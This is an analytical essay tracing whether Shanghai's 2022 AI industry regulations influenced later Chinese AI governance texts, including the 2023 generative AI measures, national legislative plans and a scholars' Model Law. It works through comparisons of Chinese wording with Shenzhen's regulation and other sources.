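# Influence of the 2022 Shanghai AI regulations on later Chinese AI governance

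## What the Shanghai Regulations say, and how influence can be tested

The Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the AI Industry (the Shanghai Regulations) are a local law passed by the Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, on 22 September 2022. They took effect on 1 October. In *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022), the state news agency Xinhua called them China's first provincial-level regulation on AI. Most of the text is industrial policy, but a short chapter near the end outlines a way to supervise AI products according to their risk.

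Since Shanghai passed its AI regulations in 2022, central agencies have issued binding rules on generative AI, legal scholars have drafted a national AI law, and other provinces and cities have passed their own AI rules. Some of these texts use regulatory mechanisms that Shanghai had already used. The similarity alone doesn't show that Shanghai was the source, because Chinese drafters at every level work from the same central plans and can write similar texts without reading each other's.

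### The rank of a local regulation

China's Legislation Law divides lawmaking power among state bodies and ranks the rules they make, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains. National laws, passed by the National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee, rank below only the constitution. Administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next. A local regulation such as Shanghai's must not contradict either, and it binds only inside the territory of the congress that passed it. Departmental rules, which ministries and central agencies issue, also rank below laws and State Council regulations but apply nationwide. If a local regulation and a departmental rule conflict, the State Council can decide in favour of the local regulation, but it must ask the NPC Standing Committee for a ruling if it prefers the departmental rule.

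The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), last amended in March of that year, reserves certain subjects for national law, including crimes, taxation and limits on personal liberty. On other subjects, a local congress may legislate if there is no national law yet, but its provisions lose their force where a later national law contradicts them. The same rule applied in 2022, when China had no national AI law. A city can therefore deal with a local problem without waiting for the central government, which can observe the result with little effort. The law does not require ministries to copy a city's rules, so any influence Shanghai had on central rules came through persuasion or convenience.

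### Seventy-two articles, seven of them on governance

The Chinese text, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), has six chapters. Articles 13 to 63 almost all promote the industry. The city is to supply public computing power on terms small firms can afford (Art. 13), open public data in fields such as health and self-driving (Art. 18) and support the design of AI chips (Art. 40). State bodies and state-owned enterprises must take the lead in adopting AI from a city list of model applications (Art. 46). Asia News Network's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI* (2022) quotes Yan Rui, the legislature's director of legal affairs, as telling a briefing that the law "places emphasis on industry innovation and guidance for future development". The city's larger AI firms had already produced 305.68 billion yuan of output in 2021, 2.28 times the 2018 figure.

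Chapter V, on governance and security, runs from Article 64 to Article 70. Two other governance clauses appear outside that chapter, and the key verb in both is "explore" (探索). Under Article 9, people and firms may innovate freely except where the law forbids it, and the city's economy and informatization department is to explore a negative list for AI research and applications. A negative list names the activities that are restricted or need permission and leaves the rest open. Shanghai had used one for foreign investment in its free-trade zone since 2013.

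Article 16, on trade in algorithm models, encourages firms or third parties to test models. If a model affects the public interest, it encourages the firm to submit an evaluation report to the authorities and explain the algorithm in terms the public can understand. The same department is then to explore a filing system for models that have been tested. Filing (备案) means registering a system with an authority rather than getting a permit. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had already required filing for some recommendation algorithms since March 2022.

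Article 66 creates an expert committee on AI ethics. The committee drafts guidelines, advises departments, encourages companies to set up their own ethics systems, and assesses the potential risks of AI in key areas such as life and health and public safety. It has no power to stop a product or fine anyone.

Article 67 forbids anyone to offer AI products that endanger national security, public safety, or users' persons, property or privacy, or that discriminate against users by ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religion. It also bars algorithmic price discrimination, consumer fraud, monopoly, forbidden uses of "deep synthesis" (the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and similar generated media), and anything else contrary to law or public morals. Article 68 requires providers of biometric identification to keep secure technical safeguards and a system for managing their algorithms. Article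 69 forbids employers to set discriminatory conditions when they use AI in hiring, promotion, scheduling or discipline. Yao (2022), reporting for a Shanghai evening paper on the day of the vote, presented the committee and the prohibitions as "behavioural bottom lines" (行为底线). The prohibitions have no penalty clause, so any punishment has to come from another law.

### One product under Article 65

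Article 65 is the centre of the governing scheme. Its opening directs the city to explore tiered governance, in which supervision gets stricter as risk rises, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. The next paragraph uses firmer wording to set out what happens to products at each level of risk.

Suppose a Shanghai company sells a program that ranks job applicants from recorded video interviews. Someone first has to decide how risky the program is, but Article 65 doesn't define high risk, give criteria or examples, or say who decides. The program could count as high-risk, since it can keep people from getting jobs and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act classed recruitment software as high-risk. But the key areas Article 66 names are life and health and public safety, not hiring.

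If the city classifies a program as high-risk, the program goes on a list and must undergo a compliance review under the principles of necessity, legitimacy and controllability. Article 65 does not specify which department conducts the review, whether it must happen before the first sale, or what happens if the program fails. It is also unclear whether this list is the same as Article 9's negative list, because neither article refers to the other.

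If the city instead rates the program low- or medium-risk, the company discloses beforehand and the authorities exercise control afterwards. The stated purpose is to let products go ahead on trial. The company would still have to guess what to disclose, and whether to disclose it to a regulator, the employers who buy the program or the applicants it ranks. "Control" could mean anything from a periodic report to an order to withdraw the program.

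The company might also ask for a sandbox. Article 65 sets no entry conditions or time limit for sandboxes and does not list the rules that one could relax. The city could relax only its own rules, so national law on personal information would still govern the interview videos.

If the company updates its model and forgets to amend its disclosure, it might avoid an administrative penalty. Article 65 lets city departments list minor violations that they will handle through criticism, guidance and a summons to a meeting instead. They do not have to make such a list, and the article does not define "minor". Any list must also be lawful, and the national Administrative Penalty Law already spared minor violations that the offender promptly corrected and that did no harm. Weng Guanxing, a lawyer at the Shanghai firm Wintell & Co, defended the leniency to Asia News Network, saying that research proceeds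 by making mistakes.

On every route the company remains subject to Article 67, but that article protects *users* from discrimination, and the user of this program is arguably the employer. Article 69 protects the applicants, and it binds the employer, not the software company.

Article 65 directs the municipal government to write the detailed procedures separately, and nearly every gap above is left for those procedures to fill. Others can learn little from a pilot that was never carried out, so any claim about Shanghai's example depends heavily on whether the city ever wrote them.

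### Shenzhen's regulation of the same months

Shenzhen, the technology hub next to Hong Kong, had started earlier. Its policymakers submitted a draft on 28 June 2021, and China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reported that the draft already provided for an ethics committee and limited testing of low-risk products. China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recorded that the legislature opened the draft for comment from 14 to 30 July 2021. The legislature adopted the final text, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), on 30 August 2022, with effect from 1 November. The Shenzhen Regulations were therefore adopted about three weeks before Shanghai's but took effect a month after them.

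| Matter | Shanghai Regulations | Shenzhen Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | List and compliance review (Art. 65) | Prior assessment and risk warning (Art. 66) |
| Low- and medium-risk AI | Prior disclosure, later control (Art. 65) | Prior disclosure, later tracking (Art. 66) |
| Trials | Sandbox, as something to explore (Art. 65) | Permission for low-risk products that lack a Chinese standard but meet advanced international ones (Art. 44) |
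| Ethics committee | Guidance, advice, risk assessment (Art. 66) | Similar work, plus supervision of firms' ethical compliance (Art. 65) |
| Explaining algorithms that affect the public interest | Voluntary (Art. 16) | Compulsory (Art. 71) |
| Breach of the prohibitions | No penalty clause (Art. 67) | Reference to penalties in national law (Art. 72) |
| Negative list, model filing, list of unpunished violations | Present (Arts. 9, 16, 65) | Absent |

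Shenzhen's text is somewhat firmer than Shanghai's, while Shanghai's contains more regulatory devices. Their lower-risk clauses are nearly identical. Shanghai's has 事前披露和事后控制 (prior disclosure and later control) where Shenzhen's has 事前披露和事后跟踪 (prior disclosure and later tracking). Both cities also ban the use of algorithms for 价格歧视或者消费欺诈 (price discrimination or consumer fraud), and both leave the tiering procedures to the city government. The texts overlap too much for this to be a coincidence. If one city borrowed from the other, the dates suggest that Shanghai borrowed from Shenzhen, whose draft was public more than a year before Shanghai's vote. Both could also have used a third text.

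"First provincial-level" is accurate, but it describes only the rank of the legislature. Shanghai is one of four cities that rank as provinces and answer directly to the central government, whereas Shenzhen is a city within Guangdong province. Shanghai's regulation was not the first AI regulation in China, although China Justice Observer's *Shanghai Promulgates China's First Local Regulations on AI Industry* (2022) calls it the first in its headline, a year after the same outlet had said the same of Shenzhen's. Provincial rank does carry some weight, since China Daily's *More than 5,000 new regulations enacted at local level in 10 years* (2025) counts 323 prefecture-level cities with legislative power. But a provincial-level regulation does not apply in other provinces. As a special economic zone, Shenzhen can also adapt national law within the zone, which Shanghai cannot do through its ordinary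 regulations.

### Pilot or common policy

The Shanghai Regulations can be read as a pilot in which the city tried out rules on a small scale and later drafters adopted the ones they liked. Chinese officials do describe local lawmaking this way. An official commentary attached to the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) cites a 2020 plan in which the central Party and government offices required Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring emerging fields, including AI. The comparable statement about Shanghai is later and looser. Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, on a visit in April 2025, urged the city to lead in AI development and governance and set an example for other regions. He did so two and a half years after the vote on the Regulations, so his remarks are better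 evidence of what the leadership wanted from Shanghai in 2025 than of what anyone had learned from the 2022 text.

The rival explanation is that the texts are similar because Shanghai and the later drafters all followed national policy. Shanghai's own documents support this a good deal. Article 71 defines AI technologies by reference to the State Council's 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's industry plan, *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (December 2021), opens by presenting AI as one of three leading industries in the national strategy. Cai Renjun, an official of the NPC Standing Committee's legislative affairs body, also told China Daily that local regulations refine and complement national ones, which implies that ideas flow mainly from the national level to the local.

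Both accounts can be partly true, since a city can carry out a national plan and still invent a clause that others copy. Researchers can separate the two by looking at details that are not in the national plan.

### The tests

The best evidence of influence is a statement by a drafter of the later text that they used the Shanghai regulations, preferably naming the clause. A general remark that the drafters "studied local experience" is much weaker evidence, because such remarks are a routine courtesy and could refer to many places.

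The next test is whether a later text shares distinctive wording with the regulations. The comparison has to be in Chinese, because translation can hide borrowing or make it appear where there is none. Article 9's 负面清单 is a "negative AI list" in the city's English version, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but a "negative checklist" in the translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). The wording must also be rare. "Necessary" and "legitimate", two of the principles for reviewing high-risk products, are standard terms of Chinese data law, so finding them in a later text would not be evidence of influence.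 Finding both together with the third principle, "controllable", attached to a list of high-risk products, would be worth noticing.

If the same scholar or official advised on both the Shanghai Regulations and a later text, that person could have carried ideas from one to the other. This overlap alone doesn't show that the later text borrowed from the Regulations, since experts bring ideas from everywhere they have worked.

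Timing can rule out influence but can hardly establish it, and draft dates matter more than adoption dates. According to MLex's *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry* (2022), Shanghai's draft was out for consultation by 2 September 2022. That was three days before Shenzhen published its final text, which a comparison of adoption dates alone would miss.

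Finally, a similarity between the Shanghai Regulations and a later text is evidence of influence only if common sources can't explain it. The 2017 plan called for AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, so an ethics clause alone doesn't show Shanghai's influence. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already had risk tiers, checks on high-risk systems before sale, and sandboxes, and Chinese lawyers followed its progress closely. Zhu translated the whole Act into Chinese at Tongji University in Shanghai (*关于欧洲议会和欧盟理事会制定有关人工智能的统一规则*) soon after the EU institutions settled the text in January 2024. The Shenzhen Regulations could equally be the source of a later rule on prior disclosure of lower-risk products. Better evidence of Shanghai's influence would be the provisions that Shenzhen lacks: the negative list for AI, the filing of tested models, list management for high-risk products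 and the list of unpunished minor violations. Even these resemble provisions elsewhere in Chinese regulation, so a single match is weak evidence. Several matches together, in similar Chinese wording, would be much harder to attribute to a shared source.

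## The 2023 generative AI measures and the national legislative plans

Less than ten months after Shanghai's vote, the central government issued China's first rule specifically for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures) are a departmental rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft alone on 11 April 2023. It issued the final text on 13 July jointly with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (the central planning agency); the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security; and the broadcasting regulator. The rule took effect on 15 August.

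### What providers have to do

Under the Interim Measures, a company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must train it on lawfully sourced data and have consent or another legal ground for using any personal information in that data (Art. 7). The company is legally responsible as a producer of online content (Art. 9). The chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate banned material such as incitement to subvert the state (Art. 4). If the company finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14).

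A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator (Art. 17). Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a licensing requirement because the assessment must come before launch. Nothing in the Shanghai Regulations is as strict, since they make evaluation reports voluntary and call only for filing to be explored.

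### What changed between April and July

Cai Peng, a lawyer at the firm Zhong Lun, compared the April draft with the final text in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023). Most of the changes loosened the requirements on companies. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final text requires effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a bad output. The final text dropped that deadline, the duty to collect users' real identities, and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. It also limited the security assessment and filing to services that can sway public opinion, whereas the draft would have imposed them on every generative service for the public.

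The final text also exempts research and in-house use that never reaches the public. In *平衡与发展* (2023), Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin of Han Kun Law Offices credit public comments for this exemption and say the regulator adopted many such comments.

The additions are more directly relevant to Shanghai's influence. The April draft had no clause on tiered supervision. In the final text, Article 3 puts generative AI under "inclusive and prudent" supervision by category and level (分类分级监管), and Article 16 directs the ministries to write tiered rules or guidelines for their own fields. The first and last sentences of Article 6, on home-grown basic technology and trustworthy tools, rework a sentence of the draft. The three sentences between them are new and promote shared platforms for training data, the pooling of computing power and the opening of public data.

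All of these clauses were introduced after 11 April 2023, when the Shanghai Regulations had already been in force for six months, so the regulations could have influenced them.

For tiered supervision, though, the content gives little reason to suspect Shanghai's influence. Articles 3 and 16 contain no list of high-risk products, compliance review, system of prior disclosure and later control, or sandbox. Shanghai also uses a different term, 分级治理 (tiered governance). The national Data Security Law of 2021 had already established protection of data by category and level (分类分级), so the regulator already had a national phrase available.

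### Fourteen shared characters

Article 6 of the Interim Measures is a better candidate for Shanghai influence. Its sentence on public data begins 推动公共数据分类分级有序开放, "promote the orderly opening of public data by category and level". The same fourteen-character phrase appears in Article 18 of the Shanghai Regulations, according to the text from the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress. Both sentences then call for expanding the supply of data for AI, though they use different verbs for "expand" (扩大 in Shanghai, 扩展 in the Interim Measures).

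The sentence just before it in Article 6 calls for better use of computing resources (提升算力资源利用效能). Article 13 of the Shanghai regulations uses almost the same words about computing infrastructure (提升算力基础设施利用效能). Article 6 therefore has two close matches in consecutive sentences, neither of which was in the April draft.

This is weak evidence of borrowing because the parts of the wording aren't rare. A Guangzhou draft on opening public data also combines "by category and level" with "orderly opening" in a single article. The draft is undated, but it cites the Data Security Law and so is later than that law. It can't show who used the words first, only that people who write data rules commonly use them.

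Article 18 builds on a "public data opening mechanism" that Shanghai already had. The city's December 2022 implementing rules on public data cite a municipal data regulation and a set of interim measures on opening public data as the mechanism's legal bases. If the full phrase comes from one of these, or from a national data policy of the same period, the drafters in Beijing could have taken it from there without consulting an AI regulation. It could also have come from Shenzhen's regulation, which shares many phrases with Shanghai's. Unless the phrase turns out to be absent from all of these texts, the match can't count as borrowing from Shanghai.

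The computing clause has a similar problem, because Shanghai was already using the central government's language on computing power when it wrote the clause that the Interim Measures resemble. Article 14 of the Shanghai Regulations commits the city to carrying out "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), a national programme for distributing data centres across the country.

These sentences may also have arrived late because the planning commission and the industry ministry joined between the draft and the final text. Promoting computing and data infrastructure is much closer to their usual work than to an internet regulator's, so they may have added their standard language. This fits Zhang's argument that both the Interim Measures and the local AI laws signal that the state wants the industry to grow. She also notes that the government turned to reviving a weak economy in 2023. A shared priority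 would produce similar clauses in both places, but it would not by itself produce fourteen identical characters, so the wording was probably copied. It is unresolved whether the source was the Shanghai Regulations or an older document behind them.

### The documented ancestry

The core duties of the Interim Measures can be traced much more clearly to earlier rules from the Cyberspace Administration. Article 17 requires filing under the agency's provisions on recommendation algorithms, dated 31 December 2021. Article 12 requires labels on generated images and video under the agency's provisions on deep synthesis, dated 25 November 2022. The April draft already cited both sets of provisions.

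The algorithm provisions took effect more than six months before Shanghai passed its Regulations, so the filing duty cannot have come from Shanghai. The deep synthesis provisions came two months after the Regulations passed, but the regulator had published a draft in January 2022. Shanghai followed the state on deep synthesis, since Article 67 of its Regulations only bars uses that the state forbids.

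Zhang presents the three rules as a sequence in which the regulator dealt with recommendation systems, then deepfakes, then generative AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She draws on Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, who regards the approach as targeted and iterative. For example, regulators wrote the filing duty for recommendation algorithms and then applied it to chatbots by cross-reference.

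The Interim Measures cite four national laws and these two departmental rules, but no local regulation. This omission alone is weak evidence against Shanghai's influence, since Chinese rules customarily cite the laws they are based on, not everything their drafters read. However, no drafter or official is known to have credited Shanghai either.

### The AI law in the legislative plans

A national AI law is the second possible route for Shanghai's influence, but China did not have one by November 2026. There were only entries in legislative work plans, the yearly lists of bills and regulations that the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee intend to work on.

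| Plan | Wording on AI | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | Draft AI Law (人工智能法草案) | Bills in preparation |
| State Council, 2024 | Draft AI Law | Bills in preparation |
| State Council, 2025 | "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作) | Main text only |
| State Council, 2026 | Speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展综合性立法) | Main text only |
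| NPC Standing Committee, 2026 | Legislative project on the "healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展) | Projects in preparation, with review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议) |

The list in which a bill appears matters more than the wording of its entry. Each State Council plan has a numbered list of bills that the State Council intends to submit to the NPC Standing Committee that year, with a drafting body named for each. A second, unnumbered list covers bills in preparation and names no drafting bodies. In the 2023 plan, the State Council (国务院, 2023) numbered 17 bills and listed another 34, including the AI law, as in preparation. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, took the AI law's entry to mean that there would be a draft that year, which the State Council had not promised.

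Other bills show that a place on either list guarantees little. A telecommunications law was in preparation in 2023 and was still in preparation in 2025 and 2026. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law moved from preparation in 2023 to the numbered list in 2025, missed that year's target and returned to the numbered list in 2026. Qi (齐, 2026) reported in *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* that it had reached the Standing Committee by September. By contrast, the National Development Planning Law moved from preparation in 2023 to the top of the numbered list in 2025 and passed in 2026.

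According to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the 2024 plan again listed the draft AI law as in preparation. The 2025 plan from the State Council's General Office (国务院办公厅, 2025) no longer includes the title in either list and has only one sentence on the subject, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture.

According to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the plan's preface promises comprehensive AI legislation and better rules on data, computing power, algorithms and other elements common to AI systems, as well as on key applications. AI does not appear among the plan's 14 numbered bills or the 28 in preparation. The AI law had a higher formal status in 2023, when it was listed by title, even though the wording of the 2026 preface suggests a revival.

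The NPC Standing Committee has its own plan, with separate lists for bills already under review, bills due for a first review and projects in preparation. In 2026, the committee (全国人大常委会, 2026) put AI among the projects in preparation, along with online violence and other subjects that had no bill title, and asked the "relevant parties" to press ahead with research and drafting. Even the titled bills in the equivalent group of the 2024 plan were unlikely to come up that year, though most would probably become law eventually, according to NPC Observer (2024). *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a summary of both plans by the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention AI.

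### Why the named law disappeared

The 2025 plan gives no reason for dropping the title. Part of the explanation may be that the State Council adopted the legislature's phrase. The NPC Standing Committee's 2024 plan already referred to "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" when the State Council still had a titled bill. That phrase is also broader, because it could cover one law, several laws or amendments to existing ones.

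A July 2024 speech suggests a more substantial reason. Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's legislative affairs body, told a conference in Beijing that overdoing safety could hold back the technology and make China lose its competitive position. According to Geopolitechs, Wang wanted courts and legislators to first interpret existing law to deal with new disputes, such as copyright in training data. Local governments or the State Council would then legislate for specific applications under authorisation. Next, short, narrow laws or amendments would fill urgent gaps. Finally, a general AI law would cover only basic questions common to the whole field. Geopolitechs concluded that no such general law would pass for at least two or three years, and so far that forecast has held.

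In October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, effective January 2026. The article supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical norms and risk monitoring. It does not set up risk tiers or product lists like those Shanghai had outlined.

Wang's scheme and the 2025 State Council plan both give local lawmaking a substantive role. The plan describes local governments' legislation as implementing, supplementary and exploratory. But Wang's example was connected vehicles, where local rules cover one product and address practical questions about its use. The Shanghai Regulations are a less obvious model for what Wang described, because they are a broad industrial statute and the city left their governing procedures for later.

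### Promises without a bill

In March 2026 the NPC Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation in its work report. Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told Global Times (环球时报, 2026) that the whole world was struggling to balance regulating AI with safeguarding it. In late May the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, promised to speed up research on a comprehensive AI law, as the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法* (2026).

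The old name, "AI Law", returned, at least in the press. After a planning commission briefing on 31 July, the technology site IT Home used it in the headline *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), about the commission's plan to speed up the legislation. On 23 October the Communist Party's top commission for internet policy issued a five-year plan that lists AI among several fields needing "foundational" legislation, according to the Beijing News in *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026). Telecommunications, whose bill had been in preparation since 2023, is also on the list.

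On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department director at the planning commission, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. The business outlet Caixin, in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), added that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Its report gives no date for a bill and names no drafting body. Wang said the government would first systematically sum up China's experience in governing AI. Local regulations could be part of that experience, but Wang did not mention any.

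### Zhi Zhenfeng on local experience

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), was more explicit about where such experience might come from. In an interview with Chen Lei for the official newspaper Legal Daily (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, July 2026), he said that court cases, local legislation and experimental legislation could provide enough examples for a later national law. He defended making rules field by field and passing a unified law once conditions are ripe. He argued that narrow rules had worked, and that industries differ so much that an early general law would contain only vague principles.

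This supports the idea that local regulations can serve as pilots, and it comes from a scholar of internet law, but it is weak evidence about Shanghai. Zhi named no city, and he was describing what local laws could contribute in future, not what drafters had already taken from them. When Chen asked what experience China had accumulated so far, Zhi listed the civil and criminal codes, the national laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and the departmental rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, but no local regulations. The English version, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), makes it harder to tell who said what because it merges Zhi's answers with those of Dai Xin, a Peking University law professor, who credited China's earlier regulation of social media, online games and e-commerce.

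Zhi also recommended sandboxes and tolerance for honest mistakes. Article 65 of the Shanghai regulations included both, though sandboxes also appeared in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. His most specific proposal was to move the Cyberspace Administration's tools of algorithm filing, transparency duties and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law.

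## Scholars' drafts of a national AI law

Zhi made his proposals in a newspaper interview, but other Chinese legal scholars have written whole bills. The first came from his own academy, CASS. A research group there released version 1.0 of its Model Law (人工智能示范法) on 16 August 2023, the day after the Interim Measures took effect, according to Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft).”* The group, led by CASS internet law specialist Zhou Hui, was surveying China's system of AI ethics review and regulation for an academy research project.

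The Model Law has no official standing. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum hosted by Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, calls it a scholars' draft. The draft appeared a few months after the State Council's 2023 legislative plan.

The group published version 1.1 on 7 September 2023. In its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), the law firm Akin Gump expected further revisions. Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024. By then the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

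### One article from two cities

Articles 15 to 22 of version 1.0 promote the AI industry. Article 16, on computing power, has the closest parallels with the Shanghai regulations. The table follows the order of Article 16's second and third paragraphs and uses the English wording of DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

| Model Law, Article 16 | Nearest local wording | Source |
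|---|---|---|
| "measures for supplying public compute resources" | 公共算力资源供给办法 | Shanghai, Art. 13 |
| "construction and utilization of public computing resource platforms" | 公共算力资源平台建设与利用 | Shanghai, Art. 13 |
| "scientific allocation of compute" | 算力科学调度 | Shanghai, Art. 13 |
| "open-source development platforms, and open-source communities" | 开源开发平台和开源社区 | Shenzhen, Art. 34 |
| "market-oriented transactions of computing resources" | 算力资源市场化交易 | Shanghai, Art. 13 |
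| "rational and orderly use of computing resources" | 合理有序使用算力资源 | Shanghai, Art. 13 |
| "efficiency of computing infrastructure utilization" | 算力基础设施利用效能 | Shanghai, Art. 13 |

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, organised the English translation of the Model Law, while the city published its own English version of the Shanghai Regulations. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress version of Article 13 lists "market transactions of computing resources", then orderly use across sectors, then efficient use of infrastructure. Two separate translations are unlikely to be this similar unless the Chinese sentences are also very similar, though they can't prove that the Chinese wording is identical.

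Most of the differences are what one would expect when a city rule becomes a national one. "The State" replaces Shanghai's economy and informatization department. The scholars also dropped extra computing power as a reward and a guarantee of affordable computing for small firms.

Shenzhen can't be the source of the Shanghai clauses in the Model Law, because the text from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress doesn't mention trading computing resources or measures for supplying them publicly. Article 34 of the Shenzhen text does encourage universities, research institutes, firms and other organisations to build computing infrastructure, open-source platforms and communities. The Model Law has the same sentence directly before the Shanghai clause on trading.

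The State Council's 2017 AI plan doesn't explain the match either, because it calls for supercomputing and cloud computing centres but not for a market in computing power. The similar clause in the Interim Measures refers to computing "resources", while Shanghai and the Model Law refer to "infrastructure". Only the opening paragraph of Article 16, on a national system of data centres, has an obvious common source, since Shanghai's Article 14 cites the same national programme.

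A policy paper on computing power from 2021 or 2022 could still be the source of both texts, but it would need to contain the supply measures, platforms, scheduling and trading in roughly that order. A simpler explanation is that the scholars combined sentences from both cities' regulations.

### Data, research and procurement

Article 18 of the Model Law, on data, is nearly as close to the Shanghai regulations. It encourages joint research on big data and AI, then supports firms that combine data with industry knowledge to develop data products for "algorithm design, model training, product validation" and use in different settings. Article 17 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress text lists the same four uses in the same order (算法设计、模型训练、产品验证、场景应用). It also has the clauses on joint research and on firms' data products, but in reverse order. The Model Law also expands "the scope of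 public data supply" for AI, as Shanghai's Article 18 does. Shenzhen's articles on data contain none of these clauses.

The match on research is weaker evidence of Shanghai's influence. Article 20 of the Model Law encourages universities, research organisations and firms to do basic research on major scientific frontiers, develop key common technologies and take on major innovation projects. Shanghai's Article 19 has all of this in the same order. But the terms for frontier problems (重大科学前沿问题) and key common technologies (关键共性技术) both appear in the 2017 plan, so the scholars could have written much of the sentence without drawing on the Shanghai regulations.

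Article 22 encourages government agencies, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and other bodies that manage public affairs to adopt AI early and to buy safe and reliable products. Shanghai's Article 46 lists the same four kinds of body in the same order and also calls for safe and reliable products, but it makes early adoption a duty. Shenzhen's Article 38 is similar but lists the bodies in a different order and has no clause on safe purchases. Shanghai's article is therefore the likelier source, though early adoption by the state is a common aim of Chinese industrial policy.

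The rest of the chapter comes from other sources. Article 21, on investment funds, closely follows Shenzhen's Article 55. Article 15 cites the 2017 plan, and Article 19 takes much of its wording from that plan. Outside the chapter, the content bans in Article 14 largely repeat the Interim Measures. The scholars compiled the bill from several existing Chinese texts, including the Shanghai Regulations.

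The same comparison with Shenzhen also weakens the case that Shanghai influenced the Interim Measures. The fourteen characters on opening public data that the Interim Measures share with Shanghai's text also appear in Shenzhen's Article 31. Article 3 of the Interim Measures uses the terms "inclusive and prudent" supervision and supervision by category and level (分类分级监管), which both appear in Shenzhen's Article 10 but not in Shanghai's text.

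### The list of unpunished violations

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that local AI rules, including Shanghai's, mostly repeat existing provisions and promote regional industry without adding new legal norms. If so, it is unsurprising that scholars borrowed mainly promotional sentences, with one notable exception.

Article 55 of the Model Law requires the national AI authority to draw up a list of minor violations in the AI industry that will not lead to administrative penalties. Officials are to use criticism, education and guided interviews to bring "citizens, legal persons, and other organizations" into compliance. The third paragraph of Shanghai's Article 65 provides for the same list and applies the same kinds of persuasion to the same three groups. The Model Law adds consultative meetings and replaces Shanghai's "may" (可以) with a requirement.

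This is the best evidence that the scholars borrowed a governance provision from Shanghai, because Shenzhen has no such clause. Shanghai had already issued a general list of minor market violations that would go unpunished in 2019, and the wording of the AI clause could come from documents of that kind. But the scholars used Shanghai's regulation elsewhere, so they had no need to look for an older text.

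They also added their own form of leniency. Under Article 69, if a firm breaks the law but its compliance system passes an evaluation, the authorities are to treat the breach as minor and exempt the firm from administrative punishment. Prosecutors may decline to prosecute a crime if the firm has completed a compliance reform.

The sandbox provision is harder to trace to Shanghai's regulations because the European proposal also had one. Article 56 of the Model Law requires the national authority to publish entry conditions, operating rules and ways of reducing participants' liability, which Shanghai's text omits.

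### Two kinds of negative list

Shanghai only planned to explore a "negative list" for AI, while the Model Law has a single national list and requires a permit for everything on it.

If the national authority added the program that ranks job applicants from recorded interviews to the list, the company would need a permit before developing or selling it (Art. 24). To get one, the company would have to be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, qualified staff, an ethics review system and emergency plans (Art. 25).

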